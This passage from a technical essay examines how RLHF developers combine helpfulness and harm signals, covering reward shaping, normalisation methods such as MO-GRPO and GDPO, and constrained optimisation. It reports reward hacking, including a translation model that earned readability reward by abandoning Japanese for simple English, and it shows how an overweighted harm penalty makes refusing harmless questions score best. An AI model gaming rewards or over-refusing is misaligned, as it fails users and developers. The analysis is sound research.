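*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the state. The reward model's score arrives with the token that ends the response, and no reward follows. RLHF typically doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1).

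A potential assigns a number to every unfinished text. Suppose it is 2 for some prompt x, and a short response takes it to 5, then 1, then 0 at the end. The bonuses are the changes in the potential, +3, −4 and −1, which add up to −2. Another response takes it to −3, then 4, then 0. Its bonuses are −5, +7 and −4, which also add up to −2. Every response to this prompt gets a total bonus of −Φ(x), so the difference in reward between any two of them stays the same. The total can differ between prompts, but responses are only compared with others to the same prompt.

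The KL penalty doesn't change this. In the earlier formula for the best policy under that penalty, the bonus multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, e^(−Φ(x)/β). The factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to one.

Strict shaping therefore can't make the ideal policy more helpful or more careful. It can only help the training algorithm assign credit for the final score to individual tokens. *RED* (2024), which gives each token its own reward, uses the theorem to argue that this leaves the direction of training unchanged. Some algorithms can't benefit even from better credit assignment. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, normally compares the total rewards of several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, so a constant added to all the totals drops out.

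It isn't clear that finer credit is worth having, either. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each segment of a maths solution by how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer, much like a difference of potentials. They estimated those chances by sampling four continuations from each of five points in the solution, and this sampling took 91% of all the tokens generated. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens and 7.8 behind after the same training time. A source of step-by-step credit that takes less compute might do better, but none of the four variants they tried beat ordinary GRPO, even with the same training time.

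### The harm penalty

The term −νC fails the test because it differs between responses. If two answers to a prompt have costs of 2 and −2, the penalty lowers the first answer's score by 2ν and raises the second's by 2ν, whereas a strict shaping bonus would have to change both scores equally. The penalty can therefore change which response is best, which is why developers add it. It did so in the earlier example, where a refusal overtook a safe partial answer.

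The harm penalty can be written as potential-based shaping, but so can any other reward for generated text. Let Φ be −νC(x, y) for a finished response and zero for an unfinished one. The bonus is then zero until the last token and −νC on the last token, which matches the penalty. Jenner and colleagues observe that if at most one path joins any two states, every reward function gives equal totals to paths with the same start and end, because there are never two such paths to compare. Text has this property because the state records every token so far. The guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged then depends entirely on Φ being zero at the end of the response, and here Φ is −νC.

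A simpler test is what the developer measures after training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reserves the term "reward shaping" for additions to a reward that leave the original reward as the standard of success. How often the bicycle pointed towards the goal, for example, doesn't matter once training is over. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues evaluate harmlessness alongside helpfulness because both matter in the trained model. Research on reinforcement learning with several objectives already distinguishes shaping a reward from combining objectives. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as a vector with one component per objective, and applies shaping to it as a separate technique. Collapsing the vector into a weighted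 sum is called linear scalarisation, which would have been a better label for the baseline in *Safe RLHF*.

Still, many people who work on language models use "reward shaping" as loosely as Dai and colleagues do. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for the choice of any auxiliary terms added to the main reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, counts terms that push a model towards desired behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy" as reward shaping. "Substantially" is vague enough to allow many terms that do change the optimal policy. The survey also warns that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit.

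Some additions fall in between. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score how well organised and sound a chain of reasoning is, and used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Results improved by up to 3.9% across a range of tasks. A bonus for good reasoning can change which of two correct solutions scores higher, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But developers who use one can check whether the answers get better, and they should see accuracy fall if they give the bonus too much weight.

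The helpfulness score can't show whether ν, the weight on harm, is set correctly. If helpfulness falls when a developer raises ν, the developer may have made a mistake or may have intended the trade-off. A bad potential in reward shaping slows training, which more training can make up for, but a bad ν is part of the goal, so a policy that learns it perfectly has learned the wrong behaviour. If ν is so high that refusing a harmless question scores best, a better training algorithm will only make the model refuse more reliably.

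### Every reward makes a trade-off

A defender of hand-set weights can argue that this is true of every reward. Labellers who give one overall preference are trading helpfulness against harm, and so were Meta's developers when they set Llama 2's safety threshold. Safe RLHF also makes this trade, since at any moment in training its policy is learning from the reward minus a multiple of the cost, but an algorithm keeps adjusting the multiple. Dai and colleagues write that their method degrades into what they call reward shaping if they stop the adjustment and remove the cost model's ability to classify responses as safe or unsafe.

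The defence works against the objection that a weighted sum is illegitimate because it changes the best policy, since any method that makes a model less harmful has to change it. But the defence doesn't help anyone choose ν. Parr remarks that designers might stop the bicycle from circling by carefully balancing the sizes of the rewards, but that this is "tricky in practice". Designers can avoid that difficulty for the bicycle because everyone agrees on the goal, and a bonus in potential form leaves the goal unchanged whatever its size. No formula does the same for helpfulness and harm, where the developer has to decide the balance itself. Dai and colleagues can still reasonably claim that a weight is an awkward way to state that decision.

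### Changing the scores themselves

Researchers also use "reward shaping" for a technique that adds no bonus and balances no objectives. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transform the scores of a single reward model so that the policy has less reason to chase extreme values. Reward hacking is the exploitation of errors in a reward, and in RLHF it is how overoptimisation typically comes about. Their method takes the score r of a new response, subtracts the score r_ref of a response from the reference model, and applies the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula:

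r_RL = σ(r − r_ref).

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. A response 1 point above the reference gets 0.73, 3 points above gets 0.95, and 6 points above gets 0.998. Going from 1 to 3 points adds 0.22, but going from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05.

Fu and colleagues tested this by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and using another language model as the judge. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

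| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% |

A win rate of 0.1% means training on the raw scores ruined the model. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so some of the damage probably came from a KL penalty that was too weak, and the sigmoid's advantage over a well-tuned baseline would have been smaller. The sigmoid also helped less under GRPO.

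With a single reference response, the sigmoid preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, including which one scores highest. But it changes the gaps between their scores, and under a KL penalty those gaps determine how often the policy gives each response. The 1999 theorem therefore offers no guarantee here either. If a developer transforms a reward and a cost separately before combining them, the balance between the two can also shift even though ν stays the same.

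## Why the weight set is not the weight that acts

Setting ν = 1 rarely makes reward and cost count equally. A signal's effective weight is its actual influence on training, which depends on the scale of its scores, how much they vary between responses, how easily the policy can improve them, and whether the signal conflicts with the other one. The training algorithm may also rescale the signals. A developer can therefore change the balance between reward and cost without changing ν.

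### Scale

Take the earlier example of a risky prompt with three possible responses, and multiply all the costs by ten.

| Response | R | C | R − C | Tenfold C | R − C with tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 | −17 |
| Safe partial answer | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | −10 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | 1 | −20 | 19 |

Multiplying the costs by ten leaves the responses in the same order and the same ones on the unsafe side of zero, so a test of the cost model's accuracy would give the same result. But at ν = 1 the refusal now scores highest. The partial answer scores highest only if ν is between 0.05 and 0.25, instead of between 0.5 and 2.5.

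Smaller changes of scale can happen whenever a developer retrains the cost model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if annotators pick the same response as more harmful 73% of the time, the fitted gap in cost is 1. If clearer instructions raise that to 95%, the gap grows to about 3, so the better labels make the cost count three times as much on such pairs. DeepMind guarded against this in Sparrow by normalising each score before adding them, but the plain formula R − νC doesn't include that step.

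### Spread and conflict

The effect of spread is easy to calculate for GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group's mean total) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a user asks how to boil pasta and the cost model gives every answer a cost of −5, the cost has no effect on training for that prompt, whatever ν is.

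Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely each signal tracks the advantage. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of signal i, σ that of the total, and Xᵢ the sum of signal i's covariances with the other signals. In a large group,

correlation of signal i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ).

For uncorrelated signals, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. If a developer adds two such signals with equal weights, and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second. To give them equal influence, the developer would have to give the first signal five times the weight of the second.

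Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used one score for accuracy and another for readability, and in the training run they plotted, the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which earned a readability score of 0.99. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

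MO-GRPO normalises each signal separately within the group and then adds the results, which brought the share down to 5.6%. It also makes the scale of each signal irrelevant. In the three-response example, with one response of each kind in the group, the partial answer gets the highest advantage at equal weights, and multiplying the costs by ten does not change the advantages.

Changing the readability score to heavily penalize output in the wrong language also helped. With that change, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's output was in the wrong language, and its translations beat the untrained model's in 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In another test, the researchers divided each score by a fixed standard deviation estimated from older data, which also stopped the reward hacking. Dividing by a constant is equivalent to setting a fixed weight, so hand-set weights can work here if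 someone measures each score's spread first, though the measurement may not carry over to other data.

The term Xᵢ in the formula brings in conflict between signals. In the three-response example, helpfulness and safety (−C) are strongly opposed, with a correlation of −0.91. If the group contains one response of each kind, the signals correlate with the advantage as follows:

| ν | Helpfulness (R) | Safety (−C) |
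|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.82 | 0.98 |

At ν = 1, the two signals mostly cancel, and the advantage follows neither closely. At ν = 3, training pushes against helpfulness on this prompt, even though the reward's weight is still 1. Signals that agree reinforce each other, so a developer who adds a second safety model that nearly duplicates the first has roughly doubled the weight on safety.

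### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a group of two responses is scored on two rewards that are each either 0 or 1, such as a correct answer and a correct format. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces a response that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns only one.

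GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then rescales their sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, the advantages are still ±0.71 when the better response earns one reward, but ±1.41 when it earns both, because each reward contributes ±0.71.

Normalising the rewards separately doesn't settle a direct conflict between them, so the developer still has to decide which matters more. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They say GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages, but at equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

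GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO in most of the comparisons. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools had an accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It got the format right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler change that also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained that way got the format right 0% of the time. This may be partly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

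A drawback of normalising within a group is that it discards the size of the differences between responses. Suppose the responses to one prompt have costs between −5.01 and −4.99, and the responses to another include a dangerous one with a cost of 8. After normalisation, the cost signal is about as strong on the first prompt as on the second, whereas raw costs would have distinguished the two.

### Difficulty

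Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight has the effect a developer would expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on competition mathematics with two rewards. One was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length.

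Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the share of responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise it. Violations clearly increased only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues think this is because writing less is much easier than solving more problems, so the policy optimizes the length reward first, almost regardless of its weight.

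GRPO's normalisation may partly explain why changing the length weight had little effect. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the only differences in total reward come from length. Halving the length weight then halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. But GDPO keeps the weight in that situation and was about as insensitive to it, so GRPO's normalisation can't be the whole reason.

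Suppose, as a made-up example, that the policy solves a problem 60% of the time if it writes as much as it likes, but 25% of the time if it stays under the length limit. With a length weight of w, the average reward is 0.6 for long responses and 0.25 + w for short ones, so short responses are better whenever w is above 0.35. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which strategy gets the higher average reward on this problem, but cutting it to 0.25 makes long responses better.

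The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. In the example, short responses now earn 0.25 × (1 + w), which is 0.5 even at w = 1, so the long ones score higher. With this conditioned reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased violations under both algorithms. The next table gives the results for GDPO with both weights at 1.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, length reward for any answer | Accuracy, length reward for correct answers only | Over the limit, any answer | Over the limit, correct answers only |
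|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| MATH | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Minerva | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 59.7% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and ran over the limit 85.6% of the time. Training with the unconditioned reward made its responses much shorter but its AIME accuracy slightly worse, while the conditioned reward improved accuracy and still kept most responses short. The conditioned reward would suit a developer who cares about accuracy, but it might not suit one who has promised users short responses, since AIME violations were about sixty times as frequent as with the unconditioned reward. GRPO made a poorer trade-off with the same conditioned reward, reaching 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% of responses over the limit.

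Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one, but it is less clear how to apply this to helpfulness and harm. In mathematics, the harder reward is also the one developers care about most. Harmlessness is often the easier goal, because a policy can reach it by refusing, but few developers would want to reward harmlessness only when the response is also helpful, since a correct refusal would then get no reward. Meta's switch for Llama 2 instead made the helpfulness reward depend on safety.

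Adding a third signal can also disturb the balance between the first two. In experiments on programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and staying short. With GDPO, length violations then rose on two benchmarks (on one, from 5.0% to 8.5%) and fell on two others (on one, from 18.4% to 13.6%), although the length weight was unchanged.

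### Combining scores as a logical AND

A weighted sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the requirement that a response should be good in every respect, and derives a different way to combine scores. They call a response good on a quality if people would prefer it to a reference response. For quality i, the probability of that is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref), the same sigmoid that Fu and colleagues applied to a single reward.

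If people judge the qualities independently, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. For the best policy under the KL penalty to favour responses in line with that product, the reward has to be its logarithm:

reward = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref).

Wang and colleagues compare two responses on two qualities. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, while the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's very high score offsets its mediocre one. But the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, compared with about 45% for the second, so at β = 1 the new reward makes the policy favour the first, more balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

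The formula also limits how much a policy can gain by being safer than it needs to be. With a reward of 0 as the reference for helpfulness and a cost of 0, the border of safety, as the reference for harm, the chances of being good on both in the running example are 11% for the harmful answer, 60% for the partial answer and 24% for the refusal. Multiplying all costs by ten changes these chances to practically zero, 82% and 27%. The partial answer still scores highest, because once a response is almost certainly safe enough, extra safety adds almost nothing.

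But this depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of scores among responses from the model before reinforcement learning. If the refusal in the example is the harmlessness reference, with its tenfold cost of −20, the partial answer is 10 points worse and has almost no chance of counting as harmless, so the refusal wins again. A developer who adopts the formula chooses references instead of a weight, and that choice has much of the same effect. It is probably easier to make, since people can read a reference response and say whether it is good enough.

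Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every KL penalty strength they tried, the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the raw sum did, as judged by a separate evaluator model. The raw sum usually lost on one of the two. The weakest part of the derivation is its assumption that judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. If someone considers an answer unhelpful because it is harmful, the product counts the harm twice.

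### Letting the algorithm adjust the weights

Several recent methods change the weights during training, or calculate them beforehand, without asking developers to state a limit. The Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF, by contrast, responds to a stated limit. If nobody states a limit or a priority, the weights have to be set by some other criterion, which may have little to do with what developers want.

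Normalising each signal separately, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do, is the simplest case. At equal weights, each signal then has about the same influence, which is a choice about priorities even if unintended. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when one objective matters more, and give safety and style as an example. A developer can still multiply each normalised signal by a hand-set weight, and that weight will keep its meaning if the signal's scale changes.

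*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one method for developers who have preferences and another for those who don't. In the first, the developer sets the weights, and the algorithm increases the whole weighted reward after a training step that reaches a combination of scores no earlier step had matched. The relative weights never change, so the method respects the developer's priorities but does not correct them. GRPO in its usual form also cancels any factor that multiplies every reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. The paper's reported gains with GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting, may therefore be chance.

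Their other method starts from equal weights and updates them from gradients, which give the direction and size of the policy change that would improve each objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. In mathematics training with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Even so, the resulting models were more concise, because the policy had learned to be brief early on and needed little further pressure. With GRPO, responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with 842 for a model trained with a fixed conciseness weight of 0.375.

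That is a sensible way to allocate training effort, but it would be a strange way to set the balance between helpfulness and harm. With only two objectives, the overlap between their gradients raises both weights by the same proportion, so whichever objective has the larger gradient gains weight. Multiplying the costs by ten would make their gradient ten times larger and shift the balance towards harmlessness, even though only the units had changed. Lu and colleagues also found limited gains for two models whose accuracy fell whenever their responses got shorter. They suggest that future work look for ways to decide which objective to prioritize in such conflicts.

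He, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAW* that policies learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every response earns a given reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GDPO enlarges that noise to the same size as a real signal. SAW therefore weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This adds under 3% to training time, compared with the 159% to 189% that He and colleagues measured for the gradient method.

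The improvements are small and don't always appear. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on a 3-billion-parameter model. Zhai, Wang and colleagues tested the same combination on writing database queries in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026). Average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.9% on their smaller model and rose from 71.6% to 72.2% on the larger one.

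SAW has two weaknesses that matter for harm. First, it depends on where a score's zero is, which is arbitrary for an ordinary reward model. If the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to all of them reduces the coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 0.08. He et al. mention this problem and suggest other ways of handling learned reward models. Second, SAW reduces the weight on rare failures. Suppose 99% of responses earn a safety reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, while half earn a helpfulness reward of 1. SAW then gives safety about 9% of the total weight. Few developers would dismiss the unsafe 1% as noise if those responses were instructions for making weapons. Developers can enter their priorities as separate multipliers, but they would have to set those by hand too.

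Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, look directly at how much room for improvement is left. They normalise each reward separately and multiply its hand-set weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the average reward as a fraction of the way from its minimum to its maximum, and the developer chooses γ. With safety at 99% of its maximum, helpfulness at 50% and γ = 0.75, helpfulness counts about 19 times as much as safety, even if the developer gave them equal weights. Should safety slip to 90%, the ratio would drop to about 3, so the method does react to deterioration. But the developer hasn't said whether 99% or 90% is good enough.

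The reweighting can make training discourage a response it would otherwise encourage. Suppose a response has a normalised advantage of 1 on one objective, which is at 90% of its maximum, and −0.5 on another, which is at 50%. Training encourages the response at equal weights but discourages it once γ exceeds 0.43. If the first objective is safety and the second is helpfulness, the policy learns to avoid a response that was much safer than the alternatives and only somewhat less helpful.

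In the experiments, the policy was more accurate than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. The share of responses over the length limit was also higher in 10 of the comparisons, but never above 1.7%. In a separate test, average accuracy was 49.9%, against 47.4% for SAW at almost the same length, though results varied by about 2 points between training runs. The researchers state that their method doesn't require the policy to keep what it has already achieved.

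*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to basing the weights on what people want. It calculates fixed weights for ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, before reinforcement learning starts. A language model rates responses on each rule, and a rule gets a lower weight if its ratings have high entropy, meaning that they spread evenly over the possible values. The weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings. *ENCORE* gives high-entropy rules less weight because they were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy was −0.96 on the Peking University group's safety data and −0.84 on Anthropic's data.

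The entropy weights scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two responses. Equal weights scored 85.5%. Most of the gain came from questions that a model shouldn't answer. With a different starting model, the entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights also beat equal weights, scoring 80.6%.

ENCORE and SAW weight signals in nearly opposite ways, since SAW gives more weight to signals whose scores vary a lot and ENCORE to those with concentrated, low-entropy ratings. Each makes some sense for its purpose, because SAW directs training towards what the policy hasn't yet learned, while ENCORE is meant to identify the rules that best match human judgement. But entropy is only a stand-in for that match, and the evidence for it comes from ten rules on two datasets. A developer with human preference data could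 fit the weights to it directly, as OpenAI did with rankings derived from a written policy. ENCORE also combines only safety rules, so the developer still has to weigh the resulting safety score against helpfulness.

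## Which trade-offs a fixed weight can reach

Correcting for scale and spread makes a weight's effect more predictable, but the developer still doesn't know whether any weight will give the balance they want. In an idealised version of RLHF with a KL penalty, a developer can get any policy that a limit on average cost would produce by training on R − νC with the right ν. This holds as long as some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. Real training departs from this ideal because networks have limited capacity, training stops early and the scores are imperfect.

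### The Pareto front

A policy's outcome is a pair of numbers, its average reward and its average cost. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. A developer can make a policy on the front more helpful only by accepting more harm.

Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an outcome on the Pareto front, because any outcome that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some outcomes on the front may not maximise the sum for any choice of weights.

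The reason is visible on a chart with reward on the vertical axis and safety (−C) on the horizontal axis, where better outcomes lie further up and to the right. Outcomes with the same total R − νC lie on a straight line that drops by ν points of reward for every point of safety gained. Maximising the total means sliding this line in from the top right, without turning it, until it touches an achievable outcome. A line with the right slope can touch any part of a front that bulges outwards, but if the front has a dent, a line of any slope touches outcomes beside the dent before it reaches those inside. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, also explains that straight lines can't be tangent to the inward-curving parts of a front.

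Suppose the partial answer in the running example is so vague that its reward is −0.5 instead of 1.5. It is still more helpful than the refusal and less harmful than the full answer, so neither dominates it. The three totals are now 3 − 2ν for the full answer, −0.5 + ν for the partial one and −1 + 2ν for the refusal. The partial answer beats the full answer only if ν is above 1.17, and it beats the refusal only if ν is below 0.5, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

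Other ways of combining objectives can select answers that lie in a dent. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a method for improving the software around AI agents, uses the weighted Tchebycheff formula. The formula measures how far each candidate falls below the best available value on each objective, multiplies these shortfalls by weights, and selects the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 3.5 points for the vague partial answer and 4 points for each of the others, so the formula selects the partial answer. But *Harmony Harness* notes that this advantage matters only when the objectives trade off. In one of its tests, the last round produced a single design that was best on both objectives.

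Dents also disappear if a policy can mix responses, which language models can do because they sample their responses. A policy that gives the full harmful answer a quarter of the time and otherwise refuses has an average cost of −1, the same as the vague partial answer, but an average reward of 0 instead of −0.5. The vague answer is then no longer on the front. Mixing two policies in different proportions gives every point on the straight line between their outcomes, which fills in any dent.

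### A limit without a matching weight

But mixing gives the Pareto front straight stretches, and a weighted sum can't single out a point in the middle of one.

In the original example, where the partial answer has a reward of 1.5, suppose there is no KL penalty and the developer wants the highest average reward with an average cost of at most zero. The best policy gives the full harmful answer one third of the time and the partial answer two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 2, and its average cost is zero because the partial answers offset the harmful ones. No policy within the cost limit can have a higher average reward, since R − 0.5C is at most 2 for all three responses.

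At ν = 0.5, the harmful answer and the partial answer both score 2, so every mix of the two does too, including the one-third mix and a policy that always gives the harmful answer. At any lower weight, the harmful answer alone scores highest, and at a slightly higher weight, the partial answer alone does. The developer therefore can't get the right mix by choosing ν.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) examines Rich Sutton's hypothesis that maximising a single reward can express any goal. He calls the belief that a well-chosen weight is enough "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, so if the best policy under a constraint has to randomise, solving an ordinary problem with a combined reward won't reliably find it.

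He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Similarly, at λ = 0.5 every mix of the harmful and partial answers has the same total, but an algorithm enforcing the limit would raise λ if the policy gave only the harmful answer (average cost 2) and lower it if the policy gave only the partial answer (average cost −1). It would leave λ unchanged only if the policy gave the harmful answer a third of the time, which makes the average cost 0.

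With many prompts, this problem is usually small. Szepesvári cites a result that a problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. If each prompt is a state and each complete response is an action, a single limit on cost requires randomising on at most one prompt. With 1,000 equally common prompts, switching one from the partial answer to the harmful one changes the average cost by only 0.003. The effect would be large only if many prompts had best responses that tied at the same weight.

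### How the KL penalty breaks ties

The KL penalty depends on how often the policy gives each response, which an ordinary reward doesn't. It therefore favours some mixes of responses over others, even when the responses have equal scores.

For a single prompt, write p(y) for the reference model's probability of response y and q(y) for the policy's. Let S(y) = R(y) − λC(y), where λ may be a multiplier or a hand-set weight. Training tries to maximise

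Σ q(y) S(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)).

The solution is the earlier formula for the best policy under this penalty:

q_λ(y) = p(y) e^(S(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) e^(S(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this policy is the best, take its logarithm and rearrange, which gives S(y) = β log(q_λ(y) / p(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for S(y) turns the quantity to be maximised into

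β log Z − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / q_λ(y)).

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between q and q_λ, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so q_λ is the unique best policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. The policy q_λ is an exponential tilt of the reference model, obtained by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by an exponential of the score and then rescaling them.

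Raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies each response's probability by e^(−δC/β) before rescaling, so probability moves from costlier responses to less costly ones. Chittepu and colleagues show that

rate of change of average cost with λ = −(variance of the cost under the policy) / β,

with the variance averaged over prompts. A variance can't be negative, so a higher λ never raises the average cost. It lowers the cost unless, for every prompt, all the responses cost the same.

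The next table applies the formula to the three responses, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives the full harmful answer 50% of the time, the partial answer 30% and the refusal 20%.

| λ | Harmful answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% | 1.62 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 36% | 3% | 0.78 | 2.33 |
| 0.83 | 36% | 57% | 7% | 0.00 | 1.86 |
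| 1 | 24% | 66% | 10% | −0.36 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1% | 70% | 28% | −1.25 | 0.81 |

The average cost reaches zero at a λ of about 0.83. Only one policy is optimal at that weight, so a developer who fixed ν at 0.83 and trained to convergence would get that policy.

A weak KL penalty still breaks the tie, but the developer has to set the weight very precisely. At β = 0.1, the right weight is about 0.54, and the policy is very close to the mix of one third and two thirds. At a weight of 0.5, the policy's average cost would be 0.88, and at 0.6 it would be −0.77. Averaging over many prompts would smooth out this jump, because the ties occur at different weights for different prompts.

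### A weight for every limit

The example illustrates a general result. If the average cost of q_λ is exactly the threshold d, then q_λ has the highest reward minus KL penalty of any policy within the limit, which is what the developer wanted. Any other policy within the limit has an average cost of d or less, so its cost penalty λC is on average no larger than that of q_λ. But q_λ has the highest total after subtracting both penalties from the reward, so the other policy must have a lower reward minus KL penalty. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, the right weight is zero.

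Conversely, a developer can train with any positive ν and measure the resulting policy's average cost. In the ideal problem, that policy is the best one for a cost limit equal to the measured cost.

Optimisation researchers usually derive the equivalence from strong duality. For each λ of zero or more, define

g(λ) = the maximum over all policies of [average R − β × KL divergence − λ(average C − d)].

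If a policy respects the limit, subtracting the last term can't lower its score. So g(λ) is never below the best result achievable within the limit. Strong duality means the lowest of these upper bounds equals that best result. In the example with the KL penalty, both are 1.68.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that strong duality holds for RLHF with several safety constraints when at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition) and the optimisation is over all possible distributions of responses. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the reward and cost scores are bounded. In the three-response example, a threshold of −2 would violate Slater's condition, because a policy could meet it only by always refusing. Raising the weight would bring the average cost ever closer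 to −2, but no finite weight would make it equal −2.

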